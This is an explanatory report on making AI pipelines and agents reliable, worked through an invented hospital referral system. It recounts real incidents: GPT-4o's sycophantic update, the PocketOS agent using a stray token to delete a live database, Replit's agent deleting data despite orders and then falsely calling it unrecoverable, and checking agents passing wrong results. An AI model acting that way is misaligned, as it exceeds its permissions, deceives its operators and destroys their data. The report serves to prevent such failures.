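Retrying a failed request works well for brief, random faults. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only once in 1,000 cases. But a damaged file will fail every time, so extra attempts add nothing, just as extra checkers add nothing when their errors have a correlation of 1. Retries can also overload other components. If three programs in a chain each make up to three attempts to call the next component, one request can become 27 requests to the last component.

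Paul and Nandy describe an incident in which a tool returned a malformed response and the system kept retrying all weekend, at a cost of $2,400. Its developers had not made it wait longer after each failure or listed this error as one it should never retry. The hospital should take both precautions and limit the total number of attempts for each letter.

### Why improving one component can worsen the whole

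According to the series formula, improving any stage improves the result. A perfect risk model would raise the share of urgent letters that are flagged from 90.3 to 95.1 percent. But in real pipelines, correcting an error can do harm if a later component has come to depend on it, as with the laboratory instrument that read too high.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a system that captions photographs. One component lists words for what it detects in the picture. A language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a third component selects the best one. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one component at a time for 1,000 images. They then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and asked people to rate the resulting captions.

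| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Badly written or implausible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of the final caption | 73.6% |
| All of these | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The difference is only 7 images in 1,000, which could be chance, but individual pictures show how a correction can make a caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component had wrongly detected a computer. When people removed that word, the language model produced a caption about a person instead of the bear, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses.

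Nushi and colleagues call such a dependence between components entanglement. Entanglement makes it hard to assign blame for an error, because a component may produce a bad output only when it receives certain inputs. The system's designers had expected improving the first component to help most, but better selection of the final caption helped more. The benefit of better selection was also limited, because only about 81 percent of the images had a suitable caption among the ten best candidates.

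The captioning system is old, and a single model can now do all three jobs, but the method still suits any pipeline whose intermediate outputs people can read and correct. The hospital's staff could correct the extracted text for 200 letters, run the rest of the pipeline and count the flags, then repeat the test with corrected forms. This would show which stage is worth improving before anyone pays to improve it. It would not show the effect of a partial improvement, because the staff's corrections imitate a nearly perfect component.

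### Containing a failure

Engineers can also limit how far an error spreads after it occurs. Paul and Nandy examined 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Silent failures occurred in 51 percent of the incidents and took 4.2 days to discover on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34 percent, a failure grew as it passed through later components. In 22 percent, the output had a valid structure but the wrong meaning. An incident could belong to more than one group.

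The researchers then built a system with six components, deliberately introduced 23 kinds of fault and tested several defences, running each scenario 100 times with and without each one. Four of the defences were:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in 30 seconds, the system stops calling a component and uses a fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 |
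| Quality gate | Software checks the content of an output before the next stage uses it | The gates caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Each component has its own memory, connections and usage limits | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |
| Typed interface | Software rejects data that does not match an agreed type | Integration failures fell by 92% |

With three or more defences, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average instead of 28.7.

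These percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check the 53 private reports, and the dataset includes only incidents with a documented cause, which excludes failures that nobody could explain. The experiments used one test system that never served real users. The faults were based on the same list of failures that the defences address, which probably favoured the defences. The baseline for recovery time was a system with only unstructured monitoring. Many teams already use retries with increasing delays, so they would probably gain less, as the paper acknowledges.

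One of the incidents is also doubtful as described. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when one program passed it to another, so it failed an exact equality test and the system dropped 23 percent of its results. In double precision, the usual format for storing decimals, these are the same number, so the test would have succeeded. Storing 0.85 at lower precision could have caused a real mismatch, but the paper does not mention that. It also credits typed interfaces with preventing the incident, although both values have the same type. The error does not invalidate the experiments, but it suggests that the researchers did not check every report closely.

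The defences are still sensible, and the hospital can estimate their value from its own figures. About 4.9 percent of urgent letters produce a faulty form. If a quality gate caught 73 percent of these forms and staff corrected them, the hospital would miss about 3 urgent patients a week instead of 5. Most of the remaining misses would come from the risk model, which runs after the gate and which the gate cannot improve.

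A circuit breaker needs a safe fallback. Suppose the risk model stops responding, and the breaker cuts it off and lets the pipeline continue without a score. Unless the nurse's screen distinguishes "not scored" from "not urgent", the breaker hides a failure that staff would otherwise have noticed. Somebody should read the unscored letters in full, and the hospital has to know how many its staff can handle, because an all-day outage would send them about 200.

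## Testing changes to models and the software around them

A page counter, a quality gate and a corrected extraction program would all protect the hospital's patients, but each would change a system that staff have already tested. A new risk model would also change that system, even if it made fewer mistakes than the old one.

### How a more accurate model can do more harm

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The software is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she accepts wrong predictions about the patients on whom she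 trusts the software most.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with backward compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 1,000 cases. The old model is right on 900 and the new one on 930, but 40 of the old successes become errors:

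| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent, but the new model fails on 40 of the 900 cases the old model got right, so compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6 percent. Users had no reason to expect those 40 errors, which make up more than half of the new model's 70. The two accuracy figures are consistent with anything from 0 to 70 new errors, so the developer has to compare the models case by case.

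This formula weights every case equally. If the 70 corrected errors were false alarms and the 40 new ones were missed urgent patients, the update would do harm despite its high compatibility. The hospital should calculate compatibility separately for urgent letters.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates hurt people's decisions by paying online workers to play a game. An AI assistant judged whether objects were defective, and the player either accepted its answer or did the task without it. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and doing the task alone earned nothing. The assistant was right 80 percent of the time, so a player who always accepted its answer would earn nothing on average. Players could earn money only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

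Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 percent. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it introduced new kinds, they did worse than players whose assistant had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn when to trust it. An incompatible update might affect a nurse less, because she can read the letter herself, while the players could not check the objects. But the players saw the result of every decision at once, and the nurse may wait months to learn that a patient was urgent, so she would adapt more slowly.

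Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but compatibility with the earlier models was only 40 to 76 percent. The earlier models were weak, so updates to a mature model would probably change less.

Developers can also train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the loss:

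total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old model got right

If λ is 1, training penalizes a new error twice as heavily as an old error that the model repeats. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the training to individual users and reported that this improved the trade-off by about 20 percent on average and by up to 300 percent for some users. The hospital has only one nurse to consider, but a developer with thousands of customers can rarely know what each of them has learned to expect.

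### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

Results can also get worse when the model itself stays the same. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the model:

| Bug | Mechanism | Requests affected |
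|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made unsuitable words or characters likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25 to 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
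| Lost words | A fault in a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, could remove the likeliest next word | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from late August |

Anthropic gave no percentages for the second and third bugs.

The first bug worsened on 29 August, when an unrelated, routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. Once a server had answered a user, it was likely to receive that user's next requests too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server.

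An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and software then chooses among the likeliest. Some of Anthropic's calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which word was likeliest, and that word could be dropped. Engineers installed a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest words. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and certain numbers of requests processed together. Using debugging tools could also change whether the fault appeared.

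Anthropic tests changes on sets of questions, has engineers try them out, and releases them to a small group first. It found that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The results also varied too much by chance. If a model normally answers 85 percent of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone can move that result by about 2 percentage points. Sending 0.8 percent of requests to the wrong server would lower it by only 0.7 points, even if every one of those answers was wrong.

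Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live system, where they could catch a routing error. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The account comes from the company responsible, but it is detailed enough for other engineers to check their own systems for the same faults.

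### An update that flattered users

OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, because its tests measured the wrong thing. An update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

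The training method rates a model's answers and makes the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added ratings from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main rating signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

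The finished model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users receives the new version and engineers compare the results with those of the old one. Users seemed to like the new version, but an A/B test that counts approval is bad at detecting flattery, because people may approve of being flattered. The new training signal also came from approval, so the test was likely to miss the same problems the signal did.

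None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. In the hospital, a nurse who says a new version "feels wrong" may likewise have noticed something that the test letters do not cover.

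### A release procedure

The hospital needs a procedure for every change, whether it affects the model, its instructions, the threshold or the software that prepares the form. Five precautions work at different points:

| Precaution | What staff do | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Record and freeze the version of every component | Which change came just before results got worse | Errors, unless staff also measure results |
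| Regression tests | Run saved letters through the whole old and new systems and compare each result | New errors on familiar cases, and parts that no longer fit together | New kinds of letter, and harm that nobody thought to measure |
| Shadow running | Let the new version process live letters without using its output | Trouble with current letters, and slow processing | Errors that both versions make, and the nurse's reaction to the new output |
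| Staged release | Use the new version for a few letters first, then for more | Frequent faults and problems in everyday use | Rare faults, and faults that appear only under heavy load |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version if results get worse | Whether the problem disappears with the old version | Any harm that has already occurred |

Freezing versions takes some effort when a supplier runs the language model on its own computers, because the supplier may change the model without changing its name. The hospital should ask for a dated version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It should also avoid making several changes at once where it can. When it does combine changes, it has to test them together, as the GPT-4o update showed.

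Because a language model's output varies, staff should first run the old version twice. If those two runs disagree on 10 of 1,000 saved letters, a new version that differs on 12 may have changed very little. If it differs on 40, somebody should read those letters and find out why.

Shadow running requires much less reading than a full review. If the two versions disagree on 40 of the week's letters, a senior nurse can read those 40 instead of all 1,000. Checks on the incoming data should run alongside it, because both versions may respond to a faulty form in the same way. If the new version includes an AI agent, the hospital also has to block the agent's actions during the shadow run.

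A staged release needs more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose a new version causes a serious failure once in 1,000 letters. A trial with 100 letters has only about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure. For a 95 percent chance, the hospital would need about 3,000 letters. That would take three weeks if the new version handled every letter and 30 weeks if it handled a tenth of them. The small first stage is still worthwhile because it limits the damage from a frequent fault.

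A rollback is also an update and can surprise users. In the example with 1,000 cases, rolling back would remove 40 errors but bring back 70 that the new model had corrected. The hospital should keep the old model ready to run, with its own threshold, and decide in advance which results would justify a rollback.

### The outages of November 2026

Conventional software provides some recent tests of these precautions. Within six days in November 2026, several large American organisations suffered outages. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* and a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail describe these, among others:

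| Date | Organisation | What stopped or slowed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email | A hidden defect that appeared under certain loads |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights nationwide, for four and a half hours | Data overload after work on a new router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking services | An internal software bug |
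| 17 November | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

#### Microsoft's hidden defect

Microsoft gave the most detailed of these accounts. In July, its engineers began installing a defective fix on the gateway servers that connect people to their mailboxes. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, the change reached systems worldwide over several weeks and caused no visible trouble for more than three months.

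According to Microsoft's final report (2026), the defect caused the outage when three conditions coincided. Planned maintenance had left fewer servers available, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American demand was at its peak. The system could normally have handled all three together, but with the defect, servers stopped responding. Software moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive.

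A slow release could not reveal the fault because the conditions that triggered it did not yet exist. A load test, which checks how a system handles heavy traffic, could have revealed it. Microsoft had run load tests, but with different traffic patterns and on less powerful machines. The defect was more likely to affect newer machines with more processor cores.

Microsoft was slow to roll back the change because its usual tools could not quickly reverse one made months earlier. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for repairing each server, including two restarts. Some servers failed again when they came back online and received the backlog of traffic. The hospital could face a smaller version of this problem if it restored its software on a Monday morning and a weekend's letters all arrived at once.

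#### The router in Arkansas

The FAA had already had a warning from an earlier failure. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress that the technician did not know the main fibre line was faulty and forced the installation through, and that a flood of signals then spread from a backup copper line across the network. L3Harris instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford's findings were preliminary, and both problems may have contributed.

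The contractor had already installed 68 of these devices elsewhere without trouble, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*. After 68 successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a much lower rate would lead to more failures. The calculation also assumes that the first 68 sites resembled the rest, but El Dorado had a faulty line that nobody knew about.

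#### The NSA and the rush to patch

Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* notes that, of the incidents it reviews, only the NSA outage has a reported link to a security patch. The patch was for PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Two flaws in PHP could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that a security firm found them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned fix, and the NSA told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

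Calling these flaws "AI-found" is only partly accurate. *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the foundation that supports PHP, people had known about them since at least 2024. Work on a fix had stalled because nobody saw a practical way to exploit them. AI agents then helped find one, which made the fix urgent.

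Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart as expected after the patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Unnamed sources gave a similar explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA mentioned only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Maintenance can include patching, so this is consistent with Clayton's explanation, but the agency has not published enough detail for outsiders to check it.

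#### Whether the outages had a common cause

Some people suspected more than coincidence, including the founder of one technology company, who called it "statistically improbable" that so many critical systems would fail by chance in such a short time. That claim depends on how often large organisations have outages in a normal week, and he gave no such figure. After the first two outages, journalists may also have reported others that would normally have received little attention.

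A broader explanation is that many organisations were patching too much too quickly. *The Washington Sun*, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress this explanation. Neither Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, nor Reuters could verify the report. Stanciuc does illustrate the pressure to patch with Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026, which corrected about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

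Pressure to patch could have contributed to several outages, but the published explanations do not show that it did. Microsoft introduced its defect in July, before the security firm found the PHP flaws, and the FAA was replacing old equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages completely unrelated, but no federal agency had published a joint examination of them when Hanson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. A common cause has therefore been neither proven nor ruled out.

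These were mostly failures of conventional systems, and none of the published explanations lists a faulty AI model as a cause. Microsoft said AI tools had nothing to do with its outage, and the US transportation secretary said the same of the FAA's new AI software. The Microsoft outage still disrupted AI products. Anthropic reported that many of Claude's requests to Microsoft's mail, calendar and search failed. The hospital's pipeline could stop in the same way even if both its models worked perfectly.

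### When to patch before testing is complete

Sometimes a hospital cannot wait several weeks for a staged release, because attackers may exploit a known flaw before it is finished. The hospital can compare the risks with a rough calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack would stop the referral system for 30 days and a faulty patch would stop it for one day. Suppose also that a day of testing would reduce the chance of a faulty patch from 10 to 2 percent. That testing would prevent an average of 0.08 days of lost service.

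If the chance of a successful attack during that day is 1 percent, the hospital loses 0.30 days on average by waiting, so it should patch immediately. At 0.1 percent, it loses only 0.03 days and should test first. The two options are equal at about 0.27 percent. This calculation leaves out that a break-in could also expose patients' records, which is a reason to patch sooner.

The chance of an attack depends on who can reach the system. A web page where doctors upload letters is more exposed than a program that runs only on the hospital's internal network. The NSA's classified network does not connect to the public internet, so the NSA may have had more time for testing. But an attacker who had got in another way could still have used the flaw.

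Even an urgent patch can go through a short version of the release procedure. The hospital can patch one copy of the system, restart it and send the fictitious test letters through the whole pipeline, which takes minutes. This would show whether any program fails to restart or no longer passes its output to the next one. Staff can then patch the other copies one at a time, with the nurse ready to sort letters without the software, and run the longer tests afterwards.

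## Limiting the damage AI agents can do by mistake

If a new risk model gives bad scores, the hospital can restore the old model and score the letters again. Restoring the old software helps much less after an AI agent has cancelled appointments and written to patients, because it does not undo those actions. The hospital therefore has to limit what an agent can do, as well as test what it produces.

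### How a wrong belief becomes an action

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which a language model plans the next step, acts through a software tool, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. An agent's "belief" here is a statement in that text that the model's later output treats as true.

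Suppose the invented hospital lets an agent manage appointments. A patient writes that she no longer needs her appointment on the 12th, because she has a new one on the 19th. The agent wrongly concludes that she has withdrawn from treatment. The mistake can spread in several ways:

- **Plan:** the agent decides to cancel both appointments and close the referral.
- **Tool call:** it sends the cancellations to the booking program, which carries them out.
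- **Message:** it reports the withdrawal to a second agent, which offers the free appointments to other patients.
- **Memory:** it saves a note that the patient has withdrawn, and uses the note when her doctor asks about her a month later.

An agent can correct a mistake by observing the result of its action, but only if the result contradicts what the agent believed. The booking program correctly reports that both cancellations succeeded, but the agent can't learn from this what the patient wanted. By the time she complains, somebody else may have her appointment.

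### What goes wrong when agents work together

The largest study of such failures is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 traces, which are full records of the agents' messages and actions, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Human experts first studied 150 traces closely and agreed on 14 ways of failing, in three groups:

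| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats finished steps, ignores part of the task or does not recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent does not ask about an unclear instruction, or does something other than what it has just said it will do |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The agents stop too early, or a checking agent accepts a wrong result |

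The checking agents often made only superficial checks, even when they were told to be thorough. In one case, agents wrote a chess program, and the check covered whether the code compiled but not whether the game followed the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of forecasting agents, where the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

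The shares describe recorded failures, not how often agents fail, and they come from older models such as GPT-4o. A language model labelled most of the traces, which is a weakness because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs and definitions. It also reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so the labeller has little firm evidence.

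Newer models still have trouble with checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Repeated steps were common in both kinds of run, so repetition alone is a poor warning sign. The gap in incorrect verification does not prove that better checking would have rescued the failed runs. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a checker can accept a wrong answer only when there is one.

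### Whether more agents mean more errors

A hospital could have several agents read the same letter, or make one agent responsible for checking the others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared such arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, planning in a computer game and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

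| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, whose answers software joins without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Agents that report to a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| A coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |

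The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53.4 percent for single agents. Agents with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the arrangements, error amplification by itself had no statistically significant effect on performance.

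The independent arrangement was also designed without a check, so the comparison is weak evidence about a system that lets independent agents vote. The type of task mattered far more than the average suggests. Agents with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where they could research different questions at the same time. On the planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every team did worse than a single agent, and the independent agents did 70 percent worse. Managing one patient's appointments is more like the planning tasks, so the hospital would probably do better with one agent and a separate check on its actions than with a team.

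### How far one error travels

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors spread when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result. The researchers inserted five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each, and counted how many later stages the fault corrupted. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application.

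| Fault | Correct final result, plain arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier information is false | 0% | 0% |
| Two earlier results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The model did the calculation itself when the calculator visibly failed, but carried on when it received a false number that looked normal. With false numbers, automatic retries reproduced the fault and delayed its discovery.

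Errors spread further in longer chains. Excluding tool failures, one fault corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that much of this growth follows from the design, because a stage that adds 5 to a wrong number has to produce another wrong number. The experiment also used one model for every part instead of a real team of agents. Its results are better evidence of which faults a model notices than of how far errors spread in a business.

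In a further test, the model recovered from 67 percent of the hidden faults when it had the correct earlier value and permission to repair the chain. Without the correct value, it recovered from 8 percent. Asking an agent to look for mistakes achieved little unless it had reliable information to check against.

### Models that trust their tools too much

An agent's tools can also be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in code with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They tested 11 model configurations from four vendors on 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some of the analyser's notes were true, while others were fabricated and claimed that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

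A false alarm never significantly lowered the models' accuracy, because they tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. A false assurance lowered detection of real flaws by 11 points for one model and 13 to 19 points for four others, compared with true notes about the same operations. Liu and Gao compare this with automation bias in people.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when the researchers repeated the test on new code. A more reliable method was to have the model check each claim in a separate request and then show it which claims were false. This recovered 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

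The study tested the models only on isolated C and C++ functions. It may understate the danger in one respect, because the models could have checked every claim against the code, whereas the hospital's agent cannot see whether a patient received a message. If the messaging program reports "sent" when the message is only queued, the agent will close the case. The hospital should therefore test what its tools report when they fail, especially whether they falsely report success.

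### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the data.

#### The founder's account

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, published a long account on X. He described the following sequence:

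1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not work.
2. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses and did not realise that it also allowed deletions.
3. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. It sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held live data.
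4. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the command deleted them too. The whole deletion took nine seconds.
5. The newest backup that PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The Verge's article *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation it can see and the question it receives, so the explanation may be plausible without being the reason for the earlier output. Investigators should rely first on the record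 of commands.

#### What others confirmed

Railway confirmed the parts that concern its own system. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that a deletion through its API took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it". Deletions made in its dashboard, the website where people manage their storage, could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway also said that the agent had used a token stored on disk, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

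The difference between the API and the dashboard had already caused trouble for another customer, who asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's technical documentation included the same warning. The token and the deletion command both worked as Railway had designed them, so the PocketOS incident was largely an integration failure.

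Railway later recovered the data from a snapshot, a stored copy of the volume that it kept for emergencies. It also changed the API to allow 48 hours for reversing a deletion, and delayed the deletion of backups. Other customers may not get the same help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for a similar recovery. Railway replied that the situation was very different because its safeguards covered the deletion of whole volumes.

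Crane's account is the main source for what the agent was trying to do, how it found the token and which instructions it had received. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. That is compatible with Crane's account, since an agent can start a task in a test environment and still have access to the live one.

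### Replit and Amazon

In a similar case earlier, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin restored the data, but the claim could have done further damage if he had believed it and stopped trying to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

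The evidence about Amazon is less clear. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated part of a live system, interrupting one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon blamed users for configuring access controls badly and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The two accounts could both be true, because an agent may choose a destructive action but access controls determine whether it can carry it out.

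### Which limits would have helped

The safest time to choose limits is before an agent makes its first mistake. Each of the following would have affected PocketOS differently:

| Limit | Likely effect at PocketOS | Cost in speed and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The token could not have deleted a volume | Staff must grant access for each new kind of task |
| Separate test and live environments | A credential from the test environment could not have reached live data | Staff maintain two systems and move finished work between them |
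| Reversible actions | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within 48 hours | Storage stays in use longer, and some data needs faster deletion |
| Isolated backups | PocketOS could have restored recent data itself | Staff pay for copies and practise restoring them |
| Spending and retry limits | None, because one command did the damage | Long tasks may stop before they finish |
| Independent verification | A separate program could have found that the volume held live data and refused the command | Every checked action takes longer, and the check can be wrong |

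Narrow permissions would have stopped the deletion earliest, but a customer can use them only if the provider offers them. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user asked for tokens limited to particular operations. According to daily.dev, Railway was still working on its token controls after the incident. PocketOS could also have kept the token where the agent could not read it, but only if somebody knew that the file existed. This is why organisations search their code for stored credentials before giving an agent access to it.

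A test environment protects live data only if nothing inside it can access the live environment. According to Crane, the agent was already working in a test environment, but the separation failed because of one file. The hospital could avoid this by running its agent on a computer that holds only test credentials and has no network connection to the live booking program.

Reversible actions and isolated backups work even if nobody predicted the mistake, and they would also have helped if a tired employee had sent the command. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect records deleted inside the database, but a separate copy can restore either the volume or the records. If the hospital copies its appointments every night, it can lose at most a day of changes, compared with three months at PocketOS. The agent must have no permission to alter those copies, or a single mistake could destroy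 both the data and the backup.

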